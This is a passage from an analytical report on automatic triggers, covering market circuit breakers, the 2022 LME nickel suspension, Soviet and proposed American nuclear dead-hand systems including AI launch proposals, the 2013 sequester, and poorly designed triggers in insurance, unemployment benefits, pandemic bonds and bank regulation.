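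Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, show how a circuit breaker can make a halt more likely even without panic. They model the same market with and without a halt, so any difference between the two must come from the halt. Investors cannot sell while trading is stopped, whatever news arrives, so they want to own fewer shares when the halt begins. The price then has to fall until someone is willing to take the shares they no longer want. The prospect of a halt affects the price more as the index nears the threshold. Prices swing more, large falls become more likely relative to large rises, and trading surges. The larger swings make the index more likely to reach the threshold.

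Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), an earlier summary of the paper, adds that a halt tends to lower share prices overall. If investors mostly trade to share risk, a halt prevents useful trades, but if they mostly speculate irrationally, it may save them money.

Halts are too rare to test this directly, so Chen and his co-authors studied periods when the market came close to one. Using records of individual trades in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020, they measured how far the market was from the nearest threshold. As the distance shrank, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, prices became more prone to sharp falls and trading increased, as in the model. These results are suggestive, but a market close to the threshold has just fallen a long way, and large falls tend to bring volatility whether or not a halt is near.

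The MWCB Working Group found no magnet effect at 7% or 13%. In 2016 another advisory panel had proposed raising the first threshold to 10%, partly because of what happened in China. The Working Group rejected that proposal based on trading in March 2020. On 11 March the index stopped falling at 6.07%, short of the first threshold. On the four days with halts, it fell again after trading reopened but never reached 13%, although it came within a percentage point on 16 March. The group inferred that prices had settled at levels unrelated to the thresholds.

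That evidence is also thin. On three of the four days, the index was down 7% within six minutes of the opening, after futures had hit their own limit overnight, so traders had almost no time to sell ahead of the halt. The fourth day is a better test because the index fell for about two hours before the halt. Just before trading stopped, most types of shares had about as much on offer at the best prices as in January, which does not fit a rush to sell, although prices were moving more than usual.

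All of this would fit a magnet effect that is weak at the American thresholds and strong at the Chinese ones. That pattern would also fit Chen's advice to set thresholds wide relative to normal price movements, and so wider in China than in the United States.

### Nickel in London, March 2022

The London Metal Exchange (LME) had no automatic halt in March 2022, and only its senior managers could suspend trading. It did have automatic price bands, which rejected orders too far from a reference price while other trading continued. A "dynamic" band limited the gap between one trade and the next, and a much wider "static" band limited how far the price could move in an hour. The staff who monitored trading could widen the bands or switch them off.

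Nickel was rising because traders feared sanctions on Russia, a major producer. Some traders had made large bets on a lower price, mainly through private deals that the exchange could not see. As the price rose, they had to provide more cash as security (margin) or close their bets by buying nickel, which pushed the price up further. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority investigated, and its *Final Notice* (2025) sets out the two days almost minute by minute.

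| London time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 March, 1.00am | Trading opens just below $30,000 a tonne |
| From about 1.47am | Staff widen the static band from $2,350 to $6,000 |
| 4.00pm | An LME committee considers a price limit and decides against it |
| 6.59pm | Trading closes at $50,300 |
| 8 March, 1.00am | Trading reopens |
| 4.49am | The price passes $60,000 and staff switch off the bands |
| About 5.30am | A board member wakes up and sees the price on his phone |
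| 6.08am | The price reaches $101,365 |
| 7.30am | Senior managers meet and decide to suspend trading |
| 8.15am | Trading stops |

A junior team in Hong Kong, usually two people, was on duty overnight. On the morning of 7 March they saw that an automatic halt had stopped nickel trading in Shanghai after a 12% rise, and they asked colleagues in London whether the LME should consider a halt too. A colleague replied that the LME did not use circuit breakers.

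Senior managers spent much of that day discussing whether the market was still orderly. The committee that met at 4pm feared that a limit would block a genuine price change, and the prevailing view was that nickel would fall when trading reopened. Nobody told the Hong Kong team how worried the managers were. The handover email explained how to let trades through and mentioned that London had switched off the bands several times during the day.

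The team suspended the static band, which had limited nickel's price rise to $6,000 an hour, because traders were phoning and emailing to complain that the system was rejecting their orders. The team thought its job was to let genuine trades happen. At 5.04am it emailed managers in London to tell them, but none of them was reading email at that hour. Without the band, nickel rose by $41,365 in 79 minutes.

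Two board members agreed shortly after 6am that they had to suspend trading, but the suspension took another two hours. They wanted to act before the 9am margin calls, which would have come to nearly $20 billion at that morning's prices and probably bankrupted several of the exchange's members. The LME then cancelled every nickel trade since midnight, with a face value of $13.4 billion, so anyone who had sold at $90,000 lost the sale. The investment firms Elliott and Jane Street challenged the decision in the High Court. The court ruled that it was lawful, according to Macfarlanes' *FCA fines London Metal Exchange in first enforcement action against RIE*. Nickel trading resumed on 16 March, but not during Asian hours until March 2023.

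In March 2025 the FCA fined the LME £9,245,900, after a 30% discount for settling. It found that the exchange had not trained its staff to recognise extreme volatility as a sign of disorder, had no written policy on when they could switch off the price bands, and relied overnight on emails that nobody read. Senior managers did not learn that the bands had been off until about 9 March 2022, and the exchange did not tell the FCA until that May.

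The fine does not prove that the bands would have prevented the disorder. Clifford Chance's *FCA LME fine highlights disorderly market control weaknesses* (2025) quotes the LME's reply that the FCA did not find that they could have. The LME does accept, in a statement carried by Markets Media's *First FCA enforcement and fine against a recognised investment exchange*, that the price rose faster than it otherwise would have. At $6,000 an hour, the price would have risen about $8,000 in those 79 minutes. Some members might still have defaulted, but the crisis would have been smaller when the managers woke up.

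The managers had all day on 7 March and chose not to act, so slow deliberation was only part of the problem. Overnight, the exchange had something close to a confirmation trigger: staff were required to alert a manager to any developing situation that could warrant a halt. But this was a standard in Kaplow's sense, and the Hong Kong team had no reason to think that a rising price met it. At 2.54am the team sent a routine email noting that nickel was up 12%. If the procedure had required a phone call after a 10% rise, a manager would have been awake almost two hours before the team switched off the bands.

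The LME has since limited nickel's daily price moves to 15%. That limit would have capped the price at about $33,300 on 7 March, a level it had passed by 7.16am.

### What makes an automatic halt tolerable

An unnecessary American halt can be acceptable because it does little harm. It lasts 15 minutes, and traders can usually enter or cancel orders while they wait. Almost all completed trades stand, apart from about 5,000 options trades that went through just after the halts of March 2020. In London the managers acted so late that they felt they had to undo a whole night's trading. An official who steps in after hours of damage may need a more drastic remedy than an immediate automatic halt.

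The American rule also applies to everyone at the same moment. A trader who wants to sell cannot go to another stock exchange and has nobody to lobby for an exception. In Hong Kong, staff switched off the bands partly because of traders' calls and emails.

The S&P 500 is a good indicator for triggering market-wide trading halts because it is hard to distort. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (MWCB) Working Group preferred it to an exchange-traded fund that tracks the same shares. In December 2020, a burst of orders sent the price of one such fund from about $365 to $378 and back in less than a second. The group still wanted an independent company to calculate the index as a backup in case the main source failed.

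Chen would also look for direct evidence of disorderly trading, since officials cannot tell panic from bad news by price alone. But the LME's managers were looking for disorder, and they decided that the market was not yet disorderly when nickel had risen by more than 60%. A measure of disorder would need its own threshold, set beforehand, so that officials would not have to argue during a crisis about whether trading was disorderly.

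The main risk of a public threshold is that investors can act on it before prices reach it. Some may sell early to avoid being stuck with their shares during a halt, which may make a share index fall faster. Their incentive to do this grows with how much they could lose by being unable to sell, so it is weak before a 15-minute pause and much stronger before a closure that lasts until the next day.

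Secrecy would remove that incentive, but the LME's experience suggests that it creates other problems. The exchange never told traders about its static bands, so they could not have planned around them. But the bands were so obscure that the outside reviewers the LME hired in 2020 to check its compliance did not know they existed. And when nickel rose by 60% in a day, no senior manager asked why the bands had not limited the rise.

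## The argument from credibility, tested on nuclear dead-hand systems

Unlike a trading halt, a threat works only if people believe in it beforehand. If carrying out a threat would hurt the government that made it, its opponents have good reason to think it won't follow through. The government can remove that reason by giving up the later decision, for instance by handing it to a machine. This works only if its opponents know it has done so, and it is worth the danger only if the machine is unlikely to act by mistake.

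The central point, which the economist Thomas Schelling made in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), is that someone who cannot back down is often in a stronger position than someone who can. An army that burns the bridge behind it can no longer retreat, so its enemy has less hope of scaring it away. Schelling also described threats that leave something to chance. A country that would never deliberately start a nuclear war can still worry its opponents by taking steps that might lead to one. In *Arms and Influence* (1966) he compared such crises to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses.

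In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn took the idea to its limit with an imaginary Doomsday Machine, a device deep underground that could destroy all human life. A computer connected to sensors across the United States would set it off if, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the country. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident and controllable. He thought the machine might do well on everything except control, and he rejected it for that reason. A single failure would kill everyone, and nobody could step in to prevent it.

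The same problem arises in ordinary economic policy, without any threats. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), by the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, uses the example of a flood plain. A government would prefer people not to build there, so it announces that it will not pay for flood defences. But once there are houses, the defences are worth their cost, and the government builds them. People foresee this, so they build the houses. The government's plan was the best one when it was announced but not later, even though nothing unexpected had happened. Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules that are slow to change except in an emergency. That exception is a problem for emergency triggers, because it would let a government abandon its plan just when the trigger is supposed to hold it to that plan.

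### A worked example

Suppose one country is thinking of seizing territory from another. The numbers stand for how good or bad each outcome is for each government.

| Outcome | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, no retaliation | +10 | −20 |
| Attack, then retaliation | −100 | −30 |

After an attack, the defender has already lost the territory, and retaliating would only lower its payoff from −20 to −30. The attacker knows this, so it expects no retaliation and attacks. Suppose instead that the defender installs a trigger that retaliates by itself, with no override, and the attacker knows about it. The attacker would then lose 100 by attacking, so it does not attack. The defender is 20 better off and never has to carry out the threat. If the defender had kept an override, the attacker could expect the defender to use it and would doubt the threat again.

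A small chance of retaliation can be enough to deter an attacker. If the attacker puts that chance at p, an attack is worth 10(1 − p) − 100p, which is negative whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. A confirmation trigger might therefore deter an attack even if the confirmer would probably refuse, so full automation adds less deterrence than it first seems to.

The defender also has to consider false alarms. Suppose the other country would respond to a mistaken launch by hitting back, causing the defender a loss of 100. If an attack was otherwise certain, the trigger prevents a loss of 20 and is worth having as long as the chance of a mistaken launch is below 20%. If the chance of an attack was only 1 in 20, the trigger prevents an average loss of 1, and the defender should accept no more than a 1% risk of a mistaken launch. The same trigger can therefore be worth having in a crisis but not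 in an ordinary year.

### How Perimeter works

The Soviet Union built the nearest real thing to Kahn's machine, though it was meant to destroy the United States and not the whole world. Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, entered service in 1985. Its purpose was to let the country retaliate even after an American strike had killed its leaders. Thompson (2009), in *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, gives the steps, drawing on Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who helped build the system:

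1. In a crisis, a high official switches the system on. The rest of the time it is semi-dormant.
2. Seismic, radiation and air pressure sensors monitor Soviet territory for nuclear explosions.
3. If they register one, the system checks for a working link to the war room of the General Staff, the top military command. If there is one, and somewhere between 15 minutes and an hour passes without further signs of attack, the system shuts down, because there are probably still officials alive who can give the order.
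4. If the link is dead, the authority to launch passes to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.
5. If the people in the bunker decide to launch, command rockets take off from hardened silos and radio launch orders to the missiles that survived the attack.

Blair's *Russia’s Doomsday Weapons* (1993) describes the final stage. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer for American nuclear missiles, had interviewed Russians who designed and operated the system. The command rockets fly for about 30 minutes over the missile fields, and the missiles fire on their signal without any action by local crews. The Soviets rehearsed this on 13 November 1984. A radio station near Moscow sent the order to a rocket at a test site, which relayed it to a missile elsewhere in the country. That missile flew to a target area in Kamchatka.

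Switching the system on only in a crisis fits the arithmetic of the example, because it limits the risk of a false alarm to the days when an attack is most likely. But Blair thought that the risk of an accidental launch, which nobody can measure, was also higher in a crisis. Requiring both an explosion and a dead link gives less protection than it seems to, since one event can cause both. A terrorist's nuclear bomb in central Moscow would set off the sensors and might also cut off the General Staff. RAND, an American research institute, treats a false indication of attack by the system as one of three main ways a nuclear war could start inadvertently, along with a false alarm from early-warning systems and the escalation of a conventional war near Russia.

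### Whether the people in the bunker decide

In Thompson's account, nothing is launched if the people in the bunker do nothing. Perimeter therefore fails the do-nothing test and is a confirmation trigger, and the duty crew confirms the launch. Yarynich stressed that the crew can launch but does not have to. He also said that the high command had rejected several earlier designs that needed no people. The journalist David Hoffman gives much the same history in his book *The Dead Hand*. According to The Independent's review of the book, Soviet leaders considered letting computers order retaliation without human control, dropped the idea, and introduced Perimeter with "relatively junior duty officers" at the end of the chain.

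Blair's 1993 account is harder to classify. He wrote that a small team had to be present only to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", and that the rest was totally automated. If the crew were no freer to refuse than the clerks who send out unemployment benefits, Perimeter became self-executing as soon as a leader switched it on. Whether they could refuse depends on their orders and training, which are secret. By 2007, Blair was calling the system semi-automatic.

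Former Soviet officials disagree even about whether the sensors were ever connected to anything. Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995) collected their testimony for the Pentagon in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*. Viktor Surikov, who said he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger, told them that the chief of the General Staff had rejected it on General Korobushin's advice and that it "was never realized". Yet Korobushin had told the same interviewer months earlier that the system existed. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that another general said the Soviets had stopped work on such triggers because they were too dangerous and unreliable, while several officials said the trigger was in place for use in crises. The officials were recalling secret work years later, and the record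 of Surikov's interview is a summary based on notes.

Even if a crew had a choice, Thompson doubts that the choice made much difference. An officer alone underground, with every sign that his country has just been destroyed and a checklist in front of him, may well follow the checklist. When Thompson asked Yarynich what he would do, Yarynich could not say whether he would push the button.

An uncertain officer does almost no harm to deterrence. An attacker who thought the officer was as likely to refuse as to launch would face a 50% chance of retaliation, and in the worked example 9% was enough to deter an attack. The example's numbers are invented, but nuclear retaliation does so much more harm than almost any attack could gain that the real threshold could be even lower. According to the Kirkus review of Hoffman's book, Soviet commanders wanted a computer because human operators might have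 pangs of conscience. For deterrence, they probably worried too much, because a few officers with a conscience would not have made it safe to attack the Soviet Union.

### A secret deterrent

The Soviet Union told nobody about Perimeter, which should have made it useless for deterring the United States. The film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) satirizes this mistake when the Soviet ambassador reveals a doomsday machine that his government had planned to announce the following Monday. Thompson found no evidence that senior officials under President Reagan knew about Perimeter. George Shultz, who was secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency, had never heard of it, and neither had the Soviet Union's lead arms negotiator. American intelligence tracked the 1984 rehearsal, but it looked like an ordinary missile test.

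The United States, by contrast, kept a command aircraft in the air at all times from 1961 to 1990, with a crew who could order retaliation if the command centres on the ground were destroyed. It made sure the Soviets knew this. This system relied more on people than Perimeter did. Blair pointed out that American commanders also had authority to retaliate if they lost contact with the country's leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil.

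The Soviets kept Perimeter secret partly because they feared the Americans would find a way to disable it. But Yarynich and Alexander Zheleznyakov, a former Soviet space official, gave Thompson another explanation, which was that Perimeter was there to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves. After the United States put Pershing II missiles in West Germany in December 1983, Soviet planners expected only 10 to 15 minutes between a radar warning and the first explosion. A leader who thought he might lose the ability to retaliate had a reason to launch at once, even if the warning was doubtful. With Perimeter on, he could wait to find out whether the radar had picked up missiles or geese, because retaliation no longer depended on his survival. Confirming an explosion at home is also much easier than confirming a launch thousands of kilometres away.

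If the two former insiders are right, secrecy did not matter much, because the people who had to believe in the trigger were in the Kremlin and knew about it. Giving up a decision in advance would then have given the leaders more time to think, whereas the usual worry is that automatic weapons leave less. But the claim rests on the insiders' word, and one of them was proud of the machine he had helped to build. Thompson reports no occasion on which Perimeter stopped anyone from launching.

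Russia has since become more open about the system. The commander of its missile forces confirmed in 2011 that it was operational. In the summer of 2025, former president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to Dead Hand in a social media post, and President Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response. An opponent can learn from such hints that the system exists, but not whether it is on or what the people in the bunker would do.

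### An American dead hand

In *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019), Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who taught nuclear strategy, proposed an automated system for the United States. They argued that new Russian and Chinese weapons were leaving the president too little time. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive and a submarine-launched one about 15, but a hypersonic cruise missile might take six. Under their plan, the president would choose responses in advance, and an artificial intelligence (AI) system would detect an attack, select one of the approved responses and order it. They acknowledged that this goes well beyond Perimeter. Their system would act on its own assessment of incoming weapons, before any had exploded, and would pass the do-nothing test.

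Much of their case is about speed, but its purpose is to make adversaries believe that no surprise attack could prevent retaliation. They also discuss building forces that can survive a first strike and hit back later, which could achieve the same credibility without an automatic launch. They object that the country would have to accept many deaths in the first strike and might lose its leaders. But an automatic counterattack would not stop missiles already in flight either. If enough submarines and mobile missiles survive, and someone is left with authority to use them, the United States does not need to answer within six minutes.

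The proposal quickly met opposition. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, noted its "eerie similarities" to the Soviet system, and O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet*, replied that the United States should still not pursue a dead hand. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, raises the technical objection that there is no data from nuclear wars on which to train an AI system. Lowther and McGiffin had conceded a similar point, that a computer can learn the board game Go by playing it repeatedly but cannot learn nuclear war that way. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, add that hackers might get in, and that a computer may act too fast for anyone to correct its mistakes. Nobody could then do what the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov did in 1983, when he judged a missile warning to be false.

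By early 2026, according to Schwartz and Horowitz, the United States, China, Britain and France had all made some public commitment to human control over nuclear weapons, but Russia had not. AI Frontiers cites a section of the American defence act for 2025 that calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and a late-2024 agreement between Presidents Biden and Xi that AI should never have the authority to start a nuclear launch.

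These commitments have the weakness described by Schelling and by Kydland and Prescott. A government that promises in peacetime to keep people in charge may change its mind in a crisis, and other countries cannot easily inspect its software. A promise of human control would also allow a system like Perimeter, provided its crew can actually refuse.

### Experiments on automated threats

No country is known to have made an automated nuclear threat in public during a crisis, so there is no historical record of how well one works. Schwartz and Horowitz instead used survey experiments, first reported in the preprint *Out of the Loop Again* (2025). They asked British participants to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia, a member of NATO, in 2030. In the scenario, President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles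 or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia.

In one version Putin keeps control of the weapons, and in the other an AI system will launch them automatically if Russia's early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. All participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed Putin's order, and those given the automated version also read that the system was on. The text in the first study also specified whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. The later two studies left that out because a real system might have an override.

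In the two public studies, each participant read one version, chosen at random. There were far fewer members of parliament (MPs), so each read both versions, in random order. The table gives the effect of automating the threat.

| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Expected chance of a nuclear launch if NATO acts | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No difference (about 39% in both versions) |
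| Support for NATO action | Lower | No significant difference | About 9 points lower |
| Expected chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

The public results support the argument that people find a threat more believable when nobody has to decide to carry it out. But this belief did not reliably change their support for NATO action. In the first study, the share who strongly opposed action rose from 10.9% to 20%, yet over 40% still supported it whichever version they read. In the second study, the effect on support was too uncertain to count as evidence.

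The MPs' answers are more puzzling, because they were less willing to defy the automated threat but thought Russia no more likely to carry it out. If automation worked by making the threat more believable, their estimates should have risen too. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate when a computer was in charge, or may have felt that backing down from an unprecedented automated threat would be easier to explain to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the study tested neither. The result comes from only 117 MPs, who all saw both versions and could guess what was being compared, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

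The design also gave the threat an advantage over a real one, because participants did not have to wonder whether the machine existed or was switched on. A real government would have to convince its opponents of both, perhaps with a public test, and they might still suspect a hidden override.

A more believable threat can be bad for everyone else. In the scenario, Putin uses automation to keep territory he has just invaded. As Schwartz and Horowitz wrote in War on the Rocks, an aggressor could use an automated system to make threats that would otherwise be hard to believe. The credibility argument explains why a government might want to bind itself, but it applies equally to a government that everyone else wants to change its mind.

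### The budget sequester of 2013

The US Congress once made a threat of this kind against itself. In August 2011 it passed the Budget Control Act, which raised the limit on federal borrowing and set up a committee of six Republicans and six Democrats to find at least $1.5 trillion in savings over ten years. If Congress did not enact at least $1.2 trillion in savings by January 2012, across-the-board cuts, known as the sequester, would make up the difference starting in January 2013. Half the cuts would fall on defence, which Republicans wanted to protect, and half on other programmes, many of them important to Democrats. The drafters meant the cuts to be so unpleasant that both parties would prefer a deal.

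The committee gave up in November 2011. President Obama said in an election debate in October 2012 that the sequester would not happen. At the start of January 2013, Congress postponed it by two months. It took effect on 1 March and cut $85 billion from that year's budget.

Strictly, the sequester fails the do-nothing test, because the cuts needed an order from the president. But the law gave him no choice about whether to issue the order or how much to cut, and Obama signed the order although he opposed the cuts. For Congress, the sequester was much closer to a self-executing trigger, since the cuts would come unless members agreed on something else.

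The trigger was public, and it fired, but it did not produce the deal, partly because the penalty was too mild. Many Republicans came to prefer the cuts to a deal that raised taxes, and many Democrats preferred them to a deal that cut pensions and health care for the elderly, which the sequester largely spared. Making a penalty certain does not help if people would rather suffer it than do what is asked of them. In the worked example, the attacker does not attack because retaliation would harm it far more than an attack could benefit it.

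Members of Congress could also hope to escape the penalty later, because Congress can change any law it passes. The two-month postponement was one sign of this. In April 2013 the cuts forced air traffic controllers to take unpaid leave, which delayed flights across the country. Within days, Congress passed a law that let the aviation agency move money to bring them back to work. Head Start, a preschool programme for poor children, lost about 57,000 places that year without similar relief. In December, Congress replaced part of the cuts planned for the next two years.

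The drafters made the cuts crude on purpose, because sensible cuts would not have frightened anyone. When the threat failed, federal agencies had to carry out cuts that no one had intended as a way to run an agency.

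## Triggers whose conditions were misjudged in advance

The sequester's drafters meant its cuts to be crude. Most drafters try to write a sensible condition, but some learn during an emergency that they got it wrong. A self-executing trigger then acts wrongly or fails to act, and nobody is responsible for correcting the mistake. This is a common objection to such triggers, and real failures support it.

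The town that closes its floodgate based on an upstream gauge could misjudge the condition in at least six ways, all of which have happened with real triggers.

| Error | At the floodgate | Real case |
|---|---|---|
| The indicator stands for the wrong thing | The gauge is on a stream that does not reach the town | US unemployment benefits, 2020–21 |
| The indicator lags | Readings arrive an hour late | US bank capital, 2006–10 |
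| The threshold is misplaced | The mark is too high | China's circuit breaker, 2016 |
| The world has changed | New car parks send rain into the river faster | Malawi's drought insurance, 2015–16 |
| An extra condition blocks action | A second gauge must also reach its mark | The World Bank's pandemic bonds, 2018–20 |
| Someone games the measure | A riverside business tampers with the gauge | US bank accounts, 2007–09 |

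### The wrong maize in Malawi

Malawi bought drought insurance for the 2015–16 growing season from African Risk Capacity, an insurer founded by African governments. The policy was parametric, meaning the payout depended on a formula rather than a survey of the damage. A model used satellite rainfall data to estimate how many people a drought would affect, and a high enough estimate would trigger a payout of up to $30 million.

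Malawi had a severe drought, but its insurance policy paid nothing. According to The Nation's *Malawi to receive K6bn drought insurance payout*, the model estimated that 20,000 people would be short of food, while Malawi's own assessment put the number at 6.5 million. African Risk Capacity (2016) found the rainfall data accurate, then surveyed households with Malawian researchers. The model assumed maize that takes 120 to 140 days to grow, but many farmers had switched to a variety that takes 90. That season's rainfall pattern was especially bad for the faster-growing maize.

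After the insurer corrected the model's assumption about maize, the results were reasonably close to conditions in Malawi. The insurer amended the policy and in November 2016 announced a payout of about $8.1 million. The money arrived in January 2017, eight months after the first press reports that Malawi had lost its cover, and came to about $1.25 for each person in need. The payout had been uncertain during the review, which parametric insurance is meant to prevent. Earlier in the review, the finance minister had expected only about $4 million, slightly less than the premium, according to The Nation's *Malawi to get K3 billion from insurer*.

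The insurer's chair said that the data countries supply for the model needed closer checking. The charity ActionAid blamed major defects in the model, the data and the insurer's process, but the insurer rejected its findings, VOA reported. The formula had been reasonable for how people farmed a few years earlier. The Sahm rule had a similar problem in 2024, when a growing workforce helped trigger it.

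### Benefits that stopped too soon

American unemployment benefits normally last up to 26 weeks. In states with high unemployment, a programme that takes effect automatically adds another 13 or 20 weeks. Bell, Hedin and colleagues show in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely for Workers* that this programme can stop while people still need it.

One indicator that triggers extended unemployment benefits is the share of insured workers claiming benefits. Since 1980 this has left out anyone already on an extension, so the extension itself helps lower the rate that keeps it going. Suppose 60 of a state's 1,000 insured workers claim regular benefits, a rate of 6%. Months later all 60 are still out of work, but 20 have used up their regular benefits and moved to the extension. The official rate is now 4%, below the 5% threshold, so the extension ends.

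Minnesota's extension of unemployment benefits ended in December 2020 because the official rate used for the trigger left out people already on extensions. That rate was 4.80%. With those people included, it would have been 7.41% and rising. The same flaw ended the programme early in 33 states and territories in 2020–21, where more than 300,000 people had been receiving the extra weeks. Some of them could move to a separate extension that Congress had passed, so the number who lost all their benefits is unknown.

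States can also use the ordinary unemployment rate, which includes the long-term unemployed, but it must be at least 6.5% and at least 10% higher than in the same period of an earlier year. California's extension began in March 2009, when unemployment was 9.7%, and ended in May 2012, when it was 10.9%. Nearly 100,000 Californians stopped receiving the extra weeks of benefits. The state would have passed the look-back test only if the rate had been 9.9% or lower in one of the comparison years, but it had been above that in all of them. The claims indicator could not keep the programme going either, because it left out people on extensions.

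Researchers whom Bell and colleagues quote attribute the look-back for claims data mainly to the cost of seasonally adjusting weekly figures. Comparing the same time of year in different years makes that adjustment unnecessary. A look-back may also prevent aid from becoming permanent in a state where unemployment is always high. But because it tests whether unemployment has risen recently, it can end benefits while jobs are still scarce. Sahm's proposal avoids this by comparing unemployment with a fixed pre-recession rate when deciding whether payments should continue.

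### The second-country condition

After the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which showed how slowly donors raise money, the World Bank sold pandemic bonds. Investors earned interest but would lose some or all of their money if a listed disease spread far enough. The money they lost would go to a fund for the poorest countries. The fund's aim, according to the World Bank's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility*, was to help prevent outbreaks from becoming pandemics.

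An Ebola outbreak could release up to $150 million, with $95 million from pandemic bonds and $55 million from related insurance. Insurance Insider ILS's *Pandemic bond back on watch after 170 Ebola deaths* gives the first threshold as 250 deaths. The outbreak that began in Congo in 2018 had killed 2,169 people by the time of GlobalCapital's *Pandemic bond's failings don't invalidate ILS yet*, but there had been no payout, reportedly because too few people had died in any other country. A World Bank official told Reuters journalist Strohecker that the bonds were for cross-border events and required a set number of cases or deaths in more than one country.

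This condition conflicted with the fund's aim, because the better health workers contained Ebola within Congo, the less likely they were to get the money for containing it. The condition was useful to the people who wrote the contract, because investors will probably accept lower interest if they are less likely to lose their money. Critics thought the terms favoured bondholders too much.

Covid-19 easily met the second-country condition, but the payout still came late. On 16 April 2020, three and a half months after the outbreak began, an independent firm found that the disease had met all the conditions. The criteria, as Townhall quoted them, also required the outbreak to grow over a defined period, which nobody can confirm until the period ends, and checking took more time. Inspenonline's *Pandemic Emergency Financing Facility allocates $195m to low-income countries to fight Covid-19*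 reports 4,653 cases in the poorest countries when the outbreak met the conditions and 35,195 by 24 April.

On 27 April the fund's steering body divided $195.84 million among 64 countries, according to the World Bank's *PEF allocates US$195 million to more than 60 low-income countries* (2020). All the money had reached them by 30 September. The total came from two groups of bonds and swaps, according to the insurance news site Artemis. The smaller group paid its full $150 million. The contracts capped the larger group's payout for a coronavirus at 16.67%, so its $275 million of cover yielded only about $46 million.

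### Bank capital as a late warning

A 1991 law requires American bank regulators to take "prompt corrective action" as a bank's capital falls. Capital is roughly a bank's assets minus its debts. A bank counts as undercapitalised if, for example, its capital is below 8% of its assets, weighted by risk. If a narrower measure of capital drops to 2% of total assets, regulators generally have to close the bank within 90 days. Officials have to issue the orders, so the rule fails the do-nothing test, but they have little choice. The law's drafters wanted regulators to step in while a bank could still cover its deposits, so that the federal deposit insurance fund would lose little or nothing.

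*Bank Regulation* (2011), a study by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines how prompt corrective action worked in the financial crisis. From the start of 2006 to September 2010, 569 banks fell below its capital thresholds and 270 of them failed. All 270 failures cost the insurance fund money, with a median loss of 27.7% of the bank's assets. Another 25 banks failed without first being classed as undercapitalised, with a median loss of 29.1%. After allowing for the banks' financial condition, GAO estimated that prompt corrective action reduced losses by 1 to 3 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

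A bank's reported capital lags its financial condition because bad loans can contain losses that the bank has not yet recorded. At the banks that later failed, bad loans rose from 0.7% of assets in early 2006 to 3.2% at the end of 2007, when the figure at healthy banks was 1.0%. Most of the failures came in 2009 and 2010.

The capital thresholds may also have been too low, since nearly half of the failed banks had been undercapitalised for no more than two quarters. Regulators raised them in 2013. But a higher threshold helps little when a bank's capital still looks healthy. GAO's *After 2023 Bank Failures, Here's Our Roadmap* reports that Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank had strong capital measures in 2022. Both failed in March 2023. China's circuit breaker is a clearer example of misplaced thresholds, because its two halts were so close together.

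Banks can also distort the indicator. Between inspections, regulators rely largely on figures that banks report themselves, and some banks that failed in 2007–09 had overstated their capital through inaccurate accounting. But officials at the deposit insurer told GAO that banks often avoid triggering the rule by holding extra capital, which makes them safer.

### Revising the condition afterwards

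Drafters can correct a bad condition before the next emergency. The American stock exchanges have repeatedly reset their halt thresholds, and African Risk Capacity corrected its maize assumption within a year. Malawi received $11.2 million after another severe drought, according to AP's *Malawi receives an insurance payout of $11.2 million for El Nino-linked drought* (2024). The payout is encouraging, but it does not prove that the correction worked, because both the drought and the policy were different.

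Legislators have done worse at revising triggers. In 2010 Congress temporarily let states compare unemployment with any of the previous three years, instead of two, when determining whether extended benefits should continue. Each state had to change its own law, and 31 did, according to the Congressional Research Service's *UI*, a report on state unemployment laws. The slump outlasted the longer look-back too. An expert quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Unemployment benefits 101* said that states would now need four years. CBPP's *Conference Agreement Far Better For Unemployed Workers and UI System* noted that Congress renewed the three-year version anyway in early 2012, and California lost its extension that May. The rule that left out people on extensions was also a revision, which Congress made in 1980, and it was still ending benefits early forty years later.

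The flaw in the bank rule was known long before the crisis. A study in the 1990s tested the thresholds on data from 1984 to 1989 and found that most banks at significant risk of failure would not have counted as undercapitalised. In 2011 GAO recommended that regulators consider triggers based on other warning signs, such as bad loans. The regulators did so but added none. After the bank failures of 2023, which may cost the insurance fund $22.5 billion, GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) proposed the idea to Congress. Congress had not acted by February 2026.

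Revision therefore works best when the people who can change the rule review it regularly, as an insurer does when it renews a policy. It works less well for rare emergencies, and it cannot help the people affected by the first one. Testing a condition on old data can reveal some flaws beforehand, as it did with the bank thresholds. In Malawi, a survey of what farmers were planting would have revealed the error before the season began.

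### Whether people would have judged better

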